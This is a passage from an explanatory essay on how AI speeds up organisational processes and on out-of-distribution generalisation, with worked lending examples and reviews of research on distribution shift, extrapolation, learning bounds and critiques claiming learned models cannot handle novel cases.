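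Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1. If AI multiplies the incoming code by ten while human effort stays the same, output rises by 26%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by practically the same amount. Amdahl's law is a special case of this function, with *a* as the share of time, *X* as the speed-up and *σ* equal to 0.5. With equal weights and unlimited code, it would allow output to double. The bottleneck in these data is therefore tighter than adding up working times would suggest, perhaps because developers can't easily turn time saved on writing code into more reviewing and testing by other people.

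The same researchers looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new products grew in most of them, but people's total use of new products in the first three months after launch didn't grow in any. The extra products may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of value, because a developer could put more improvements into each release.

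### A conference with twice as many papers

Academic conferences don't control how many papers people write, so the number of cases they must decide can multiply. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 contains 1,665. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC committee attributes the pressure to AI tools that let people produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, and possibly many more without new rules. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also rose, from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

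A conference can't let its queue grow, because it has to announce its decisions on a fixed date. The 2027 deadline was 2 November and authors will hear on 1 February, so the cycle time is about three months regardless of how many papers arrive. Extra papers instead reduce the attention each one gets. The committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper, each member would have had about 24 papers to read in earlier years and would now have about 50.

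The committee responded mainly by making it harder to submit. Under the STOC rules for 2027, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions, every paper is public and carries its authors' names, and at least one author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. The video takes much more effort to make if the author doesn't understand the proof. Making papers public also helps reviewers work faster, because they can give a paper to a language model without breaching confidentiality. The committee calls the rules experiments. Submissions still roughly doubled, and the increase doesn't show how many more there would have been under the old rules.

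### Battle plans in seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH. Software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools and then competed against human staff. In the second experiment, the task was to plan strikes on given targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, or about 400 times as many plans per minute.

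Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software as being as accurate as people. It mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, a rate that would have exceeded 90% after a single adjustment. The two accounts are compatible because people also made mistakes.

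The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment, 48% of human plans were viable, and each attempt took around 19 minutes. The best AI system reached 97%, and the systems took less than a minute. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that at least one of the algorithms beat people on both speed and errors. The best system's result overstates what a commander would get from a typical one, but it shows what is achievable.

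How much time this saves depends on how the commander uses the plans. In the second experiment, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 plans for roughly 20 problems within an hour. An officer who spent one minute checking each plan from a single vendor would need more than 100 hours. But the officer may need only one good plan per problem. If 97% are viable, the first plan she checks will usually do, whereas at 48% she would check about two on average. A reliable tool therefore saves checking time as well as drafting time, provided she can recognise a bad plan, and subtle errors make that difficult. The experiments timed only the production of plans, which was very fast. People still have to approve an order to strike and carry it out.

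### Removing approvals

An organisation can change the rest of the process, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Many approvals exist because individual judgments were slow to make and hard to check. If a model predicts well enough for some class of cases, the organisation can let a rule decide them instead of a committee. Suppose the lender lets a rule approve simple, low-risk applications, and 70% qualify. Without the committee and the valuation, these take three days, while the rest still take ten. The average falls to 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1 days, which is almost twice as fast. Speeding up assessment alone would make the process at most 1.25 times as fast. The committee also has 30 files a week to read instead of 100, so the difficult applications may move faster too.

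He and colleagues compare their software company with firms that bought computers between the 1970s and the 1990s. Those investments raised productivity only once firms had also reorganised their work, and today's modest gains for whole organisations could likewise be early ones. However, approvals have uses besides correcting predictions. Code review spreads knowledge of the product among colleagues, and a committee makes someone answerable for a loan. Removing an approval saves waiting time but loses these benefits, and the loss may take years to appear.

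There is good evidence that redesigning a process can speed up an organisation, though some of it involves no machine learning. Woznitza and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a radiographer reported each chest X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results directly to a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung-cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The later trial allowed immediate reporting but didn't require it, and used AI to sort the queue of X-rays in an otherwise unchanged process. The contrast suggests that the direct route to the scan mattered more than the order of the queue, although the earlier study was smaller.

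Fuster, Plosser, Schnabl and Vickery (2019), in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, found that American lenders with a fully online application process handled applications about 20% faster than other lenders, without higher default rates. Moving documents online can save time no matter how a lender predicts risk, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of machine learning alone.

Late in the study, the software company began to replace human approval of some pull requests with AI review and automatic approval, which reduced its overall cycle time. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. These checks cover short periods and miss many kinds of damage, such as undiscovered security holes or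 code that has become hard to maintain.

Breast-cancer screening provides stronger evidence, because researchers followed patients for long enough to find the cancers that screening had missed. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a randomised trial called MASAI, a model's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and the model also marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. Doctors later found a cancer that screening had missed in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 of every 1,000 in the group with standard double reading. That difference may be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of the confidence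 interval was an 18% increase. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and was equally good at clearing healthy women.

The number of readings by radiologists fell by 44.2%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists reductions between 38% and 63% from MASAI and other evaluations, one of them a simulation, and argues that averaging them would be misleading. A screening programme controls the size of the reduction by setting the risk score above which a second radiologist must read the mammogram. These figures measure workload. Whether women get their results sooner depends on whether they had been waiting for a radiologist or for something else, such as a weekly batch of letters.

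In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the programme gave up only a second opinion. Organisations seem more reluctant to remove the last person from a decision. Few of the British financial firms surveyed in October 2026 planned to let AI agents approve outcomes for customers.

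## What makes a case out-of-distribution

An out-of-distribution case, such as the kelp farm, is one that the training distribution would never or almost never produce, but researchers often use the term more loosely. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies it whenever the training and test data have different distributions. By that definition, a month's applications are out-of-distribution if bakeries send 55% of them instead of 50%, even though the lender has seen every kind of firm among them hundreds of times. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise this usage because people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on unfamiliar data in general. "Distribution shift" is a clearer term for the change in the share of bakeries.

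### Five kinds of change

Let *x* be what the lender knows about an applicant and *y* whether the applicant repays. The probability of each pair can be split in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*).

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(*x*), changes, but firms with the same description repay as often as before. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a seaside town, and restaurants go from 10% of applications to 40%. If its model misjudges 15% of restaurants and 4% of other firms, the overall error rises from 5.1% to 8.4%, even though the model is no worse at judging either group. The lender can predict this increase from its old test results if they include enough restaurants.

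In a label shift, the outcomes change in frequency, P(*y*), but defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. Suppose a recession doubles the share of applicants who would default from 5% to 10%. The model still gives the bakery a 10% chance of default. By Bayes' rule, the odds should rise by a factor of (10/90)/(5/95), or about 2.1, which makes the chance 19%. With £1,000 to gain and £6,000 to lose, the expected payoff falls from £300 to −£330, so the loan officer should now refuse the loan. The lender can easily make this correction once it knows the new default rate.

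In a concept shift, the relation between input and outcome, P(*y* | *x*), changes. After a jump in energy prices, a bakery with the same accounts as last year's borrowers may be much more likely to fail than they were. Nothing in the application looks unusual, so the lender may notice the change only when loans go bad. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model trained before 2023, which may answer that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, although he has since moved to Inter Miami.

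New inputs may also be ones that the training distribution could never produce. The kelp farm is such a case if all the lender's files date from before anyone sold carbon credits. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the idea of a changed relation doesn't apply here, because the training distribution doesn't determine P(*y* | *x*) for an *x* that it cannot produce. Nobody can say, then, whether kelp farms default more often than they did in the old data. Chen and Xia instead match new cases with old ones so that the matched cases are close together overall, and measure how much the outcomes differ within the pairs. The lender might compare kelp farms with market gardens, but it would need some outcomes for kelp farms, and the result would depend on which firms it counts as close.

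Finally, a case can be a new combination of familiar parts. The lender may have files on many bakeries and many businesses run from boats, but none on a bakery on a boat. If its files record 20 trades, 15 regions, 10 loan purposes and 8 forms of ownership, there are 24,000 possible combinations, so at least 14,000 of them won't appear in 10,000 files. A model can handle a new combination well if the effects of the parts add up, for example if the boat bakery has a bakery's sales and a boat's mooring fees. It will do worse if the parts interact, as when damp on the boat ruins the flour.

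Authors name these changes differently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for the appearance of new classes, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses it for a changed relation between input and outcome. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the appearance of a new class as an example of label shift. Readers who see a claim that a model handles "semantic shift" therefore need to check which change was tested.

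### Rare, deceptive and unpredictable cases

A rare case is one that the training distribution produces, but seldom. If one applicant in 1,000 is a funeral director, the lender's 10,000 files will contain about ten. The model may make poor predictions for funeral directors with little effect on its overall test score, but collecting more files of the same sort should help. Rare and out-of-distribution cases differ by degree. A kind of firm that makes up one applicant in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 files, so its absence doesn't prove that the lender will never see one.

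Adversarial inputs look ordinary, but somebody has altered them to mislead a model. For example, an applicant might discover that the model marks down business plans containing the word "seasonal" and remove the word. Because attackers search for a model's worst mistakes, the failure rate under attack is poor evidence of how often the model fails on honest but unfamiliar applications, such as the kelp farmers' loan request.

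In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, to which people can attach probabilities, from uncertainty, to which they cannot. Whether governments will still recognise carbon credits in 20 years may be uncertain in Knight's sense, which concerns what anybody can know about the future. "Out-of-distribution" describes how a case relates to a particular set of examples. If the government guaranteed the kelp farm's loan in full, the application would still be unfamiliar, but the lender could be confident of getting its money back. An ordinary bakery's application would be familiar, even though the bakery's prospects may depend on whether there is a war.

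### The same case, described differently

Whether the kelp farm lies outside the data depends on how it is described to the model. If the description covers only income, debts and years in business, the farm may have nearly the same numbers as dozens of bakeries, but if the business plan is included, the farm is unlike anything in the files. The shorter description leaves out what is unusual about the farm without making the model's answer more reliable, so a familiar-looking input may come with an unexpected outcome.

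Which cases look unusual can depend on how the data are described, even when the descriptions contain the same information. A common way to find unusual cases is to estimate the density of training examples around each point and flag the points where it is low. Suppose 40% of the lender's firms have a turnover between £50,000 and £100,000, and another 40% have one between £1 million and £1.5 million. Per £1,000 of turnover, the small firms are ten times as densely packed, so the large firms look unusual. If the lender records the logarithm of turnover instead, the small firms spread over one doubling and the large firms over only 0.58 of a doubling. The large firms are then about 1.7 times as densely packed, so the small firms look unusual.

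If *z* = *f*(*x*) is a reversible redescription of *x*, the density at *z* is the density at *x* divided by |*f* ′(*x*)|, the amount by which *f* stretches the scale there. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that, under weak assumptions, some reversible description gives every point the same density, and others reverse the ranking of points by density. Even someone who knew the training distribution perfectly would therefore need a reason to prefer one description before using density to pick out unusual cases. The problem may also matter in practice, since Le Lan and Dinh cite earlier experiments in which models fitted to photographs of animals and vehicles failed to flag pictures of house numbers as unusual.

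Describing applications in a different but reversible way, such as by taking logarithms, can't change how often a given group of firms applies. If the lender's distribution never produces kelp farms, it still won't under the new description. It is harder to say which cases occur "almost never", because every application is unique in some detail, and somebody has to decide which details matter when counting similar ones.

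### Interpolation and extrapolation

Extrapolation means predicting beyond the range of the training examples. With one measurement, such as loan size, the range runs from the smallest loan in the training examples to the largest. With several measurements, researchers often use the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training examples. With two measurements, if each example were a pin on a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the pins.

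Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 measurements, a new point almost never lies inside the hull. A point is outside if some weighted sum of its measurements is larger than for any training example, and each additional measurement creates more ways for this to happen. They cite a theorem from 1988 about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point is almost certain to lie outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds about

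2^(*d*/2)/*d*.

This comes to about 670,000 examples for 50 measurements and 11 trillion for 100.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in three standard image collections. They also looked at the 512 numbers that a trained network uses to represent each image. When they picked ten of these numbers at random, 90% to 95% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. When they picked 30, 0% to 14% did. Image models are still very accurate on such test sets, so being outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure.

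Those test images came from the same source as the training images, so a point can lie outside the hull without being out-of-distribution. A point inside the hull can also be out-of-distribution. If the lender has files only on firms with fewer than five employees or more than 500, a firm with 50 falls between the two groups but is unlike any previous borrower.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that Balestriero and colleagues looked for the hull in the wrong space. He compressed the 128 numbers in the last layer of small image classifiers to eight, or even four, with little loss of accuracy. In this compressed form, nearly all test images lay inside the hull. But compression can itself create this result. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that when a program draws the corners of a high-dimensional cube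 in two dimensions, some can land inside the hull of the others, even though no corner of the original cube is an average of the others.

For judging new cases, Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful finding is that distance from the nearest training example predicted the classifier's mistakes better than whether an image lay inside or outside the hull. He could compare the two because about half the test images lay outside the hull when he compressed each image to 16 numbers. The networks were small and classified only handwritten digits and tiny photographs, but the result suggests checking how close a new applicant is to the lender's most similar past borrowers, using a description that captures what matters for repayment.

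Outcomes can also go beyond the training range, as when a heatwave is hotter than any on record. Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, trained models to predict properties of materials and molecules after setting aside the 5% of examples with the highest values. In the cases they plotted, the standard models seldom predicted values above the training range. Their method starts from a known material and predicts how much the new material's differences from it change the property. Its predictions went somewhat beyond the range, and in one database it reduced the average error for a measure of stiffness from about 58 gigapascals to 46. A lender has the same problem if its largest past loss was £50,000 and its model never predicts a bigger one.

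### Materials that only seemed unfamiliar

People's intuitions about which cases are unfamiliar can be wrong. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests on three materials databases. For each test, they trained models without a whole group of materials, such as everything containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and then tested the models on that group. The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a material forms from its elements.

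Most of these tests turned out to be easy. Li and colleagues measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. In one database, a neural network scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements they left out, and a much simpler model made of decision trees did so for 68%. Both did badly on a few non-metals, mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

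To find out why, the researchers mapped how the models represented each material and measured how densely the training materials covered each part of the map. When they left magnesium out of the training data, 76% of the magnesium materials still fell in well-covered regions. When they left out oxygen, 87% of the oxygen materials fell outside those regions, and *R*² was close to 0 for those and above 0.9 for the rest. For models trained only on simpler materials, materials with five or more elements are new combinations of familiar parts. 92% of them lay inside the covered region, though other researchers had presented success on them as an emergent ability of large models.

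More training data improved predictions for materials inside the region the data covered, but it helped little outside that region and sometimes made predictions worse. In the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 materials to a million made the average error on hydrogen materials five times as large. The added materials contained no hydrogen, and they strengthened the model's tendency to overestimate. In one database, however, predictions for hydrogen materials still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, so the model could help rank candidates even though the predicted values were wrong.

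The way the elements were described helps explain the good results. Most of the models received facts about each element, such as its position in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data still resembled some that were included. A language model that received element names as text did worst in most of the tests that left out an element, although it predicted ordinary test materials well. Similarly, a lender might get better predictions for the kelp farm by describing its profit margin, seasonality and number of customers than by entering a trade code that no earlier borrower had.

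There are two reasons for caution. First, the density on the map matched the errors only on average, and the map was one of many possible descriptions, so it is open to Le Lan and Dinh's objection. Second, the energies came from physical calculations that follow the same laws for every element, but no such laws guarantee that kelp farms repay loans for the same reasons as market gardens.

### A bound on the error

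Learning theory can limit how badly a model does after a distribution shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result, which covers yes-or-no predictions:

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + *d*/2 + *λ*.

The last two terms depend on the set of rules that the analysts could have fitted. The divergence *d* is twice the largest gap, for any pair of these rules, between how often the two disagree on old cases and how often they disagree on new ones. The term *λ* is the lowest sum of error rates on old and new cases that any single rule achieves.

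The proof takes three steps:

1. The model can be wrong on a new case only if the best joint rule is also wrong or the two disagree. Its error on new cases is therefore at most the joint rule's error there plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of *d*, they disagree on new cases at most *d*/2 more often than on old ones.
3. On old cases, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors there.

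Adding these up gives the bound.

Suppose the lender's model is wrong on 5% of old applications, half the divergence is 0.30, and the best joint rule is wrong on 1% of old applications and 1% of new ones. The model's error on new applications is then at most 0.05 + 0.30 + (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.37. The true error could be much lower, because the 0.30 comes from the pair of rules with the largest gap, and the lender's model may not be in that pair. If the model and the best joint rule disagree on only 5% of new applications, the first step limits the model's error to 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06.

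The bound therefore gives the lender no guarantee of an error below 37%, but the actual error could be much lower. Predicting failure would require a lower limit on the error, and this theorem supplies only an upper one. When theorists say that a model has no guarantee on unfamiliar cases, they mean that they can't prove from the available information that it will do well, though it still may.

The lender can estimate the divergence without waiting to see who repays. Its analysts train a second program to tell old applications from new ones by checking whether two lending rules disagree on an application. If the best such program mislabels 35% of each group, half the divergence is 1 − 0.35 − 0.35 = 0.30, before correcting for sampling error. But the lender can't estimate *λ* without outcomes for some new applicants. After a concept shift, *λ* may be large, because no single rule fits both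 the old and the new outcomes.

Bounds of this kind have had limited practical use. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 of them and found that none of the original papers had calculated a complete value. They adapted four for neural networks and tested them on images of digits and on X-rays. The test conditions were favourable: every new input could also have occurred in training, and the relation between input and outcome stayed the same. At first all four bounds on the error rate were above 1, so they did not rule out a model that was wrong every time. Using part of the training data to tighten the calculation made some of them informative.

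### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem appears to give a stronger reason for pessimism. It states that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases, on average over all possible patterns. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of porridge, but loans work equally well. Suppose the lender records whether each firm is over five years old, whether it owns its premises and whether it has other debts. That makes eight kinds of firm, of which the files cover six, and all six repaid. There are four possibilities for the other two kinds, since each could either repay or default. Whatever a method predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one possibility, wrong about both in another and right about only one in the remaining two. If all four possibilities are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time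 on average.

The theorem depends entirely on the assumption that they are equally likely, which means that six kinds of firm repaying gives no information about the other two. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that people have called blue for 1,000 years. On a uniform assumption, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that assuming a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The theorem is related to David Hume's doubt that past experience can justify any conclusion about the future, and it applies to a loan officer's reasoning as much as to a program's.

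David Wolpert published the first of these theorems in the 1990s. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he describes the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing methods, not a claim about the world, and concludes that a method's performance depends on how well it suits the problems people give it. He adds that showing the world to be non-uniform isn't enough to justify a particular method, because the method has to suit the patterns that occur. Without some assumption about these patterns, there isn't even a reason to choose the model that scores best on held-back examples over the one that scores worst.

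There is evidence that common methods suit many real problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Random data can hardly ever be compressed (the chance of saving ten or more bits is at most 1 in 512), but real data sets usually can be. The researchers used trained networks to compress the outcomes in many real data sets to far below their original size. They also found that the language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and that networks designed for images did well on tables of data about topics such as flight delays.

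How simple a rule is also depends on how the case is described. *Limitations*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, gives an example. A rule such as "the firm repays if an odd number of the three facts are true" takes a large decision tree to express. If the lender records whether the number of true facts is odd, the same rule needs only that one entry. A preference for simple rules is therefore an assumption about the world, and it works when people have chosen descriptions that make the important patterns simple.

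The theorem also isn't specifically about distribution shift, and Goldblum and colleagues treat the two as separate problems. The averaging argument would be the same if the two missing kinds of firm were regular applicants that happened to be absent from the files. The theorem therefore gives no particular reason to trust a model's answer about a new bakery but not its answer about the kelp farm.

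## The argument that learned models cannot predict unfamiliar cases

The theorems about distribution shift don't settle how well the lender's model will do on the kelp farm. Some writers think the answer follows from what a learned model is. Teppo Felin and Mari Sako argue this in their 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, and Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, give a longer version. The argument has five premises:

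1. A learned model's output is a function of past data.
2. The most consequential decisions concern situations for which such data are missing, contested or wrong.
3. A function of past data cannot be reliable in those situations.
4. People can reason against the data they have and run experiments that create new data.
5. Nobody can automate those steps.

Felin and Sako conclude that models suit recurring, well-defined problems with plenty of data, and that relying on people works better when a problem is open-ended, controversial or new. They call the ability in premise 4 "counter-to-data" reasoning, which means refusing to accept what the evidence seems to show, then looking for or creating evidence that could prove the doubters wrong.

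The conclusion also requires the premise that people decide better than models in these situations. Suppose that 30% of the unfamiliar firms a model approves default, compared with 35% of those the loan officers approve. The model is unreliable and the officers know how to run experiments, but the lender would still lose less money by using the model.

### Past data and past experience

Premise 1 is nearly true. Training sets a model's adjustable numbers using examples from the past. But the model's output also depends on its input, which can be new. If the loan officer gives a language model this morning's report on carbon-credit prices, the answer can reflect facts that did not exist when the model was trained.

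The output also depends on the model's design. Suppose the lender has files on three market gardens of one, two and three hectares, which earn £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000 a year. A straight-line rule predicts £100,000 for a ten-hectare garden. A decision tree, which predicts the average of a group of similar examples, can't predict more than £30,000. Both can fit the three files perfectly. Their predictions for the large garden differ because their designers built in different assumptions, and either could be right. Felin and Holweg acknowledge in a footnote that such design choices amount to small theories about what matters.

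People also have only past experience and innate or acquired preferences to go on, so Hume's doubt applies to the loan officer too. If premises 1 and 3 proved that a model can't be reliable on the kelp farm, they would prove the same about her.

Felin and Holweg reply that people contribute more of their own to what they learn from data than models do. A child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years. Developers trained the large language models of early 2024 on an estimated 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about 350,000 times as much. The comparison is good evidence that people learn more from each example, which helps when examples are few. It doesn't show how well a model will handle a new case after training on trillions of tokens.

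### Important decisions with and without precedents

Felin and Sako say that data are inherently lacking for highly consequential, forward-looking decisions, but they don't measure how many important decisions are like this. Many important decisions have thousands of precedents. Every day, courts decide whether to jail people before trial and hospitals decide whether to recall women after mammograms, and these decisions matter enormously to the people affected.

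Their main example of a decision without data is Airbnb. In 2008 its founders proposed that travellers stay in strangers' homes instead of hotels. Investors and hotel experts dismissed the idea. The founders reasoned that it could work if they could match travellers with hosts and create trust between them, for instance with ratings. They experimented until they had evidence that it worked.

Felin and Sako write that no data suggested the idea for Airbnb was plausible, but that depends on how one describes the idea. Nobody had records of a company like Airbnb, but people had long rented out rooms and holiday homes, and eBay buyers had used ratings to decide which strangers to trust since the 1990s. Airbnb was a new combination of familiar parts, like the bakery on a boat. Existing data could help with the parts, but couldn't show whether travellers who trusted strangers to post them goods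 would also trust strangers to host them overnight.

### "No guarantee" and "fails"

Premise 3 is correct if it means only that past data alone can't prove a model will do well on unfamiliar cases, as the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues illustrates. The stronger reading, that the model will do badly, doesn't follow from this and is sometimes false. When Li and colleagues removed every material containing a given element from the training data, their models still predicted most of those materials well.

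Felin and Holweg defend the stronger reading by imagining a language model trained in 1633 on everything people had written by then. Nearly all of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe. They argue that the model would therefore call Galileo's view delusional, because it treats frequent claims as true and can't check them. It would also be unable to distinguish Galileo's claims from the astrology of Tycho Brahe, the leading astronomer of the previous generation.

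The model might well give the majority view, as most learned people did in 1633. Even Brahe believed in astrology and rejected a moving Earth. The thought experiment compares a typical model with an exceptional person. Galileo also had new data from observing Jupiter's moons and the changing phases of Venus through a telescope. The model's training texts would include his published reports, so it could reproduce both his arguments and his opponents'. Which view it gave would depend partly on how its makers trained it to answer questions.

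*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model somewhat like this, with 13 billion adjustable numbers, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The researchers tested whether such models could write programs in Python, a language that appeared about 60 years later. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function correctly by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

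All the correct solutions were single lines or small changes to the examples, and models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better. The old-text models improved slowly as they got larger. The training data included some later text, since the model had information about the New Deal and the United Nations, so Levine and colleagues can't be certain that it was never trained on code. Even so, the result counts against the claim that a model can do nothing useful with inputs its training distribution would never produce. It doesn't show reliability, because a problem counted as solved if one of 100 attempts succeeded. That low success rate is still useful in programming, where anyone can run the attempts and see which one works.

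A closer test of the 1633 case would be to see whether a model can arrive at discoveries made after its training data end. Levine and colleagues suggest trying this with inventions such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

Felin and Holweg also claimed in 2024 that language models can't produce new knowledge except by chance. This claim now looks wrong. The organisers of the STOC conference complain that AI tools let people write papers on important problems without understanding them, which would hardly be possible if the tools could only restate what people had already published.

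### The alphabet puzzle

Felin and Sako also support premise 3 with puzzles that people find easy. One uses an alphabet in which *b* and *u* have swapped places. If "a u c d" becomes "a u c e", what should "q r s t" become? The rule replaces the last letter with the next one in the new alphabet, so the answer is "q r s b".

Their evidence comes from an experiment by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell that used rearranged alphabets and rows of symbols. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), the 136 human participants got 75.3% of the problems right, while GPT-4 got 45.2% and the older GPT-3 got 48.8%.

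*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT models generally named the letter after "a" in the new alphabet correctly but often failed to use the new order in the analogy. Felin and Sako go further than this evidence when they list naming that letter among the tasks models struggle with.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had offered a possible explanation a year before the column, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They suspected that GPT-4 was losing count of where letters stood in a shuffled list. They gave puzzles with a fully shuffled alphabet to 196 people, to GPT-4, and to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. People did significantly better than plain GPT-4. The version with code did about as well as people, using the code only to look up the positions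 of letters.

This suggests that the model could find the rule but not carry it out. However, Webb and colleagues told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. They also tested the version with code on only 120 problems, too few to rule out a moderate difference from human performance.

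Other results suggest that models learn something between stored answers and a fully general rule. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama-3.1 70B, a model from Meta, became less accurate the more the alphabet differed from the usual one. A model that had fully learned the rule would do equally well with any alphabet.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examined how two small models internally solved such puzzles with the ordinary alphabet. After two examples, both models largely solved the "next letter" puzzles. They used a three-stage process that they also used for puzzles about which items in a sequence repeat, although the first stage relied on different components. A lookup table of memorised answers would not work like this. But when the rule was to replace the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet, one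 of the models got that letter right only 23.6% of the time after two examples.

### The Alice puzzle

In Felin and Sako's other word puzzle, Alice has four brothers and one sister, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is two, because Alice is also his sister, but many models answered one.

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested dozens of models on the question, using four different sets of numbers. On average, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most models stayed below 20%. These averages include results from prompts that told the model to write only the answer.

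The average combines very different scores on versions that should be equally hard. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister, which is the version in the column. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised the average scores of several models, even though the puzzle already called her "she". Most of the models were nearly perfect on related questions, such as how many siblings Alice has, so they could follow the family relations and do the addition.

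Felin and Sako conclude from such failures that language models repeat memorised patterns and can't reason on the spot. Nezhurina and colleagues found correct reasoning behind most of the better models' correct answers and concluded, more cautiously, that this reasoning is fragile. Their conclusion fits the data better, since memorised patterns alone would seldom produce a correct explanation.

The puzzle is also an odd example of an unfamiliar case, because brothers, sisters and small numbers appear throughout the text that developers use for training. It shows that a model can fail on a question made entirely of familiar parts, so a lender can't assume that its model is safe to use on every application that looks ordinary.

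Newer models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, still gave uneven results on versions of the puzzle. All the models in these experiments are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A current model's success on the column's exact puzzles would also be weak evidence, because the questions and answers have been online for years. A fair test would need new alphabets and new family relationships. The column also mentions ARC, a set of hidden visual puzzles on which people were still ahead of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024.

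### Investors who use data

Felin and Sako cite two studies of start-ups, which are closer to the decisions they have in mind. In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2023) studied the effects of adopting machine learning and similar tools at venture-capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies. He used plausibly random differences in how far firms automated their screening to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the kind of firm that adopts them.

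According to Bocconi University's summary, the tools made firms better at picking start-ups that survive and raise more money later. The improvement was limited to start-ups whose business resembled that of earlier companies. The firms also moved more of their money into such start-ups, which made them less likely to back a company that later had a major success, such as a stock-market flotation or a highly cited patent. HEC Paris describes the investors as more efficient but more conservative.

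The finding supports part of premise 3, since the tools gave no detectable advantage with unusual start-ups, but it doesn't show that the tools were worse than people at judging them. The firms missed major successes at least partly because they chose to put more money where the tools worked.

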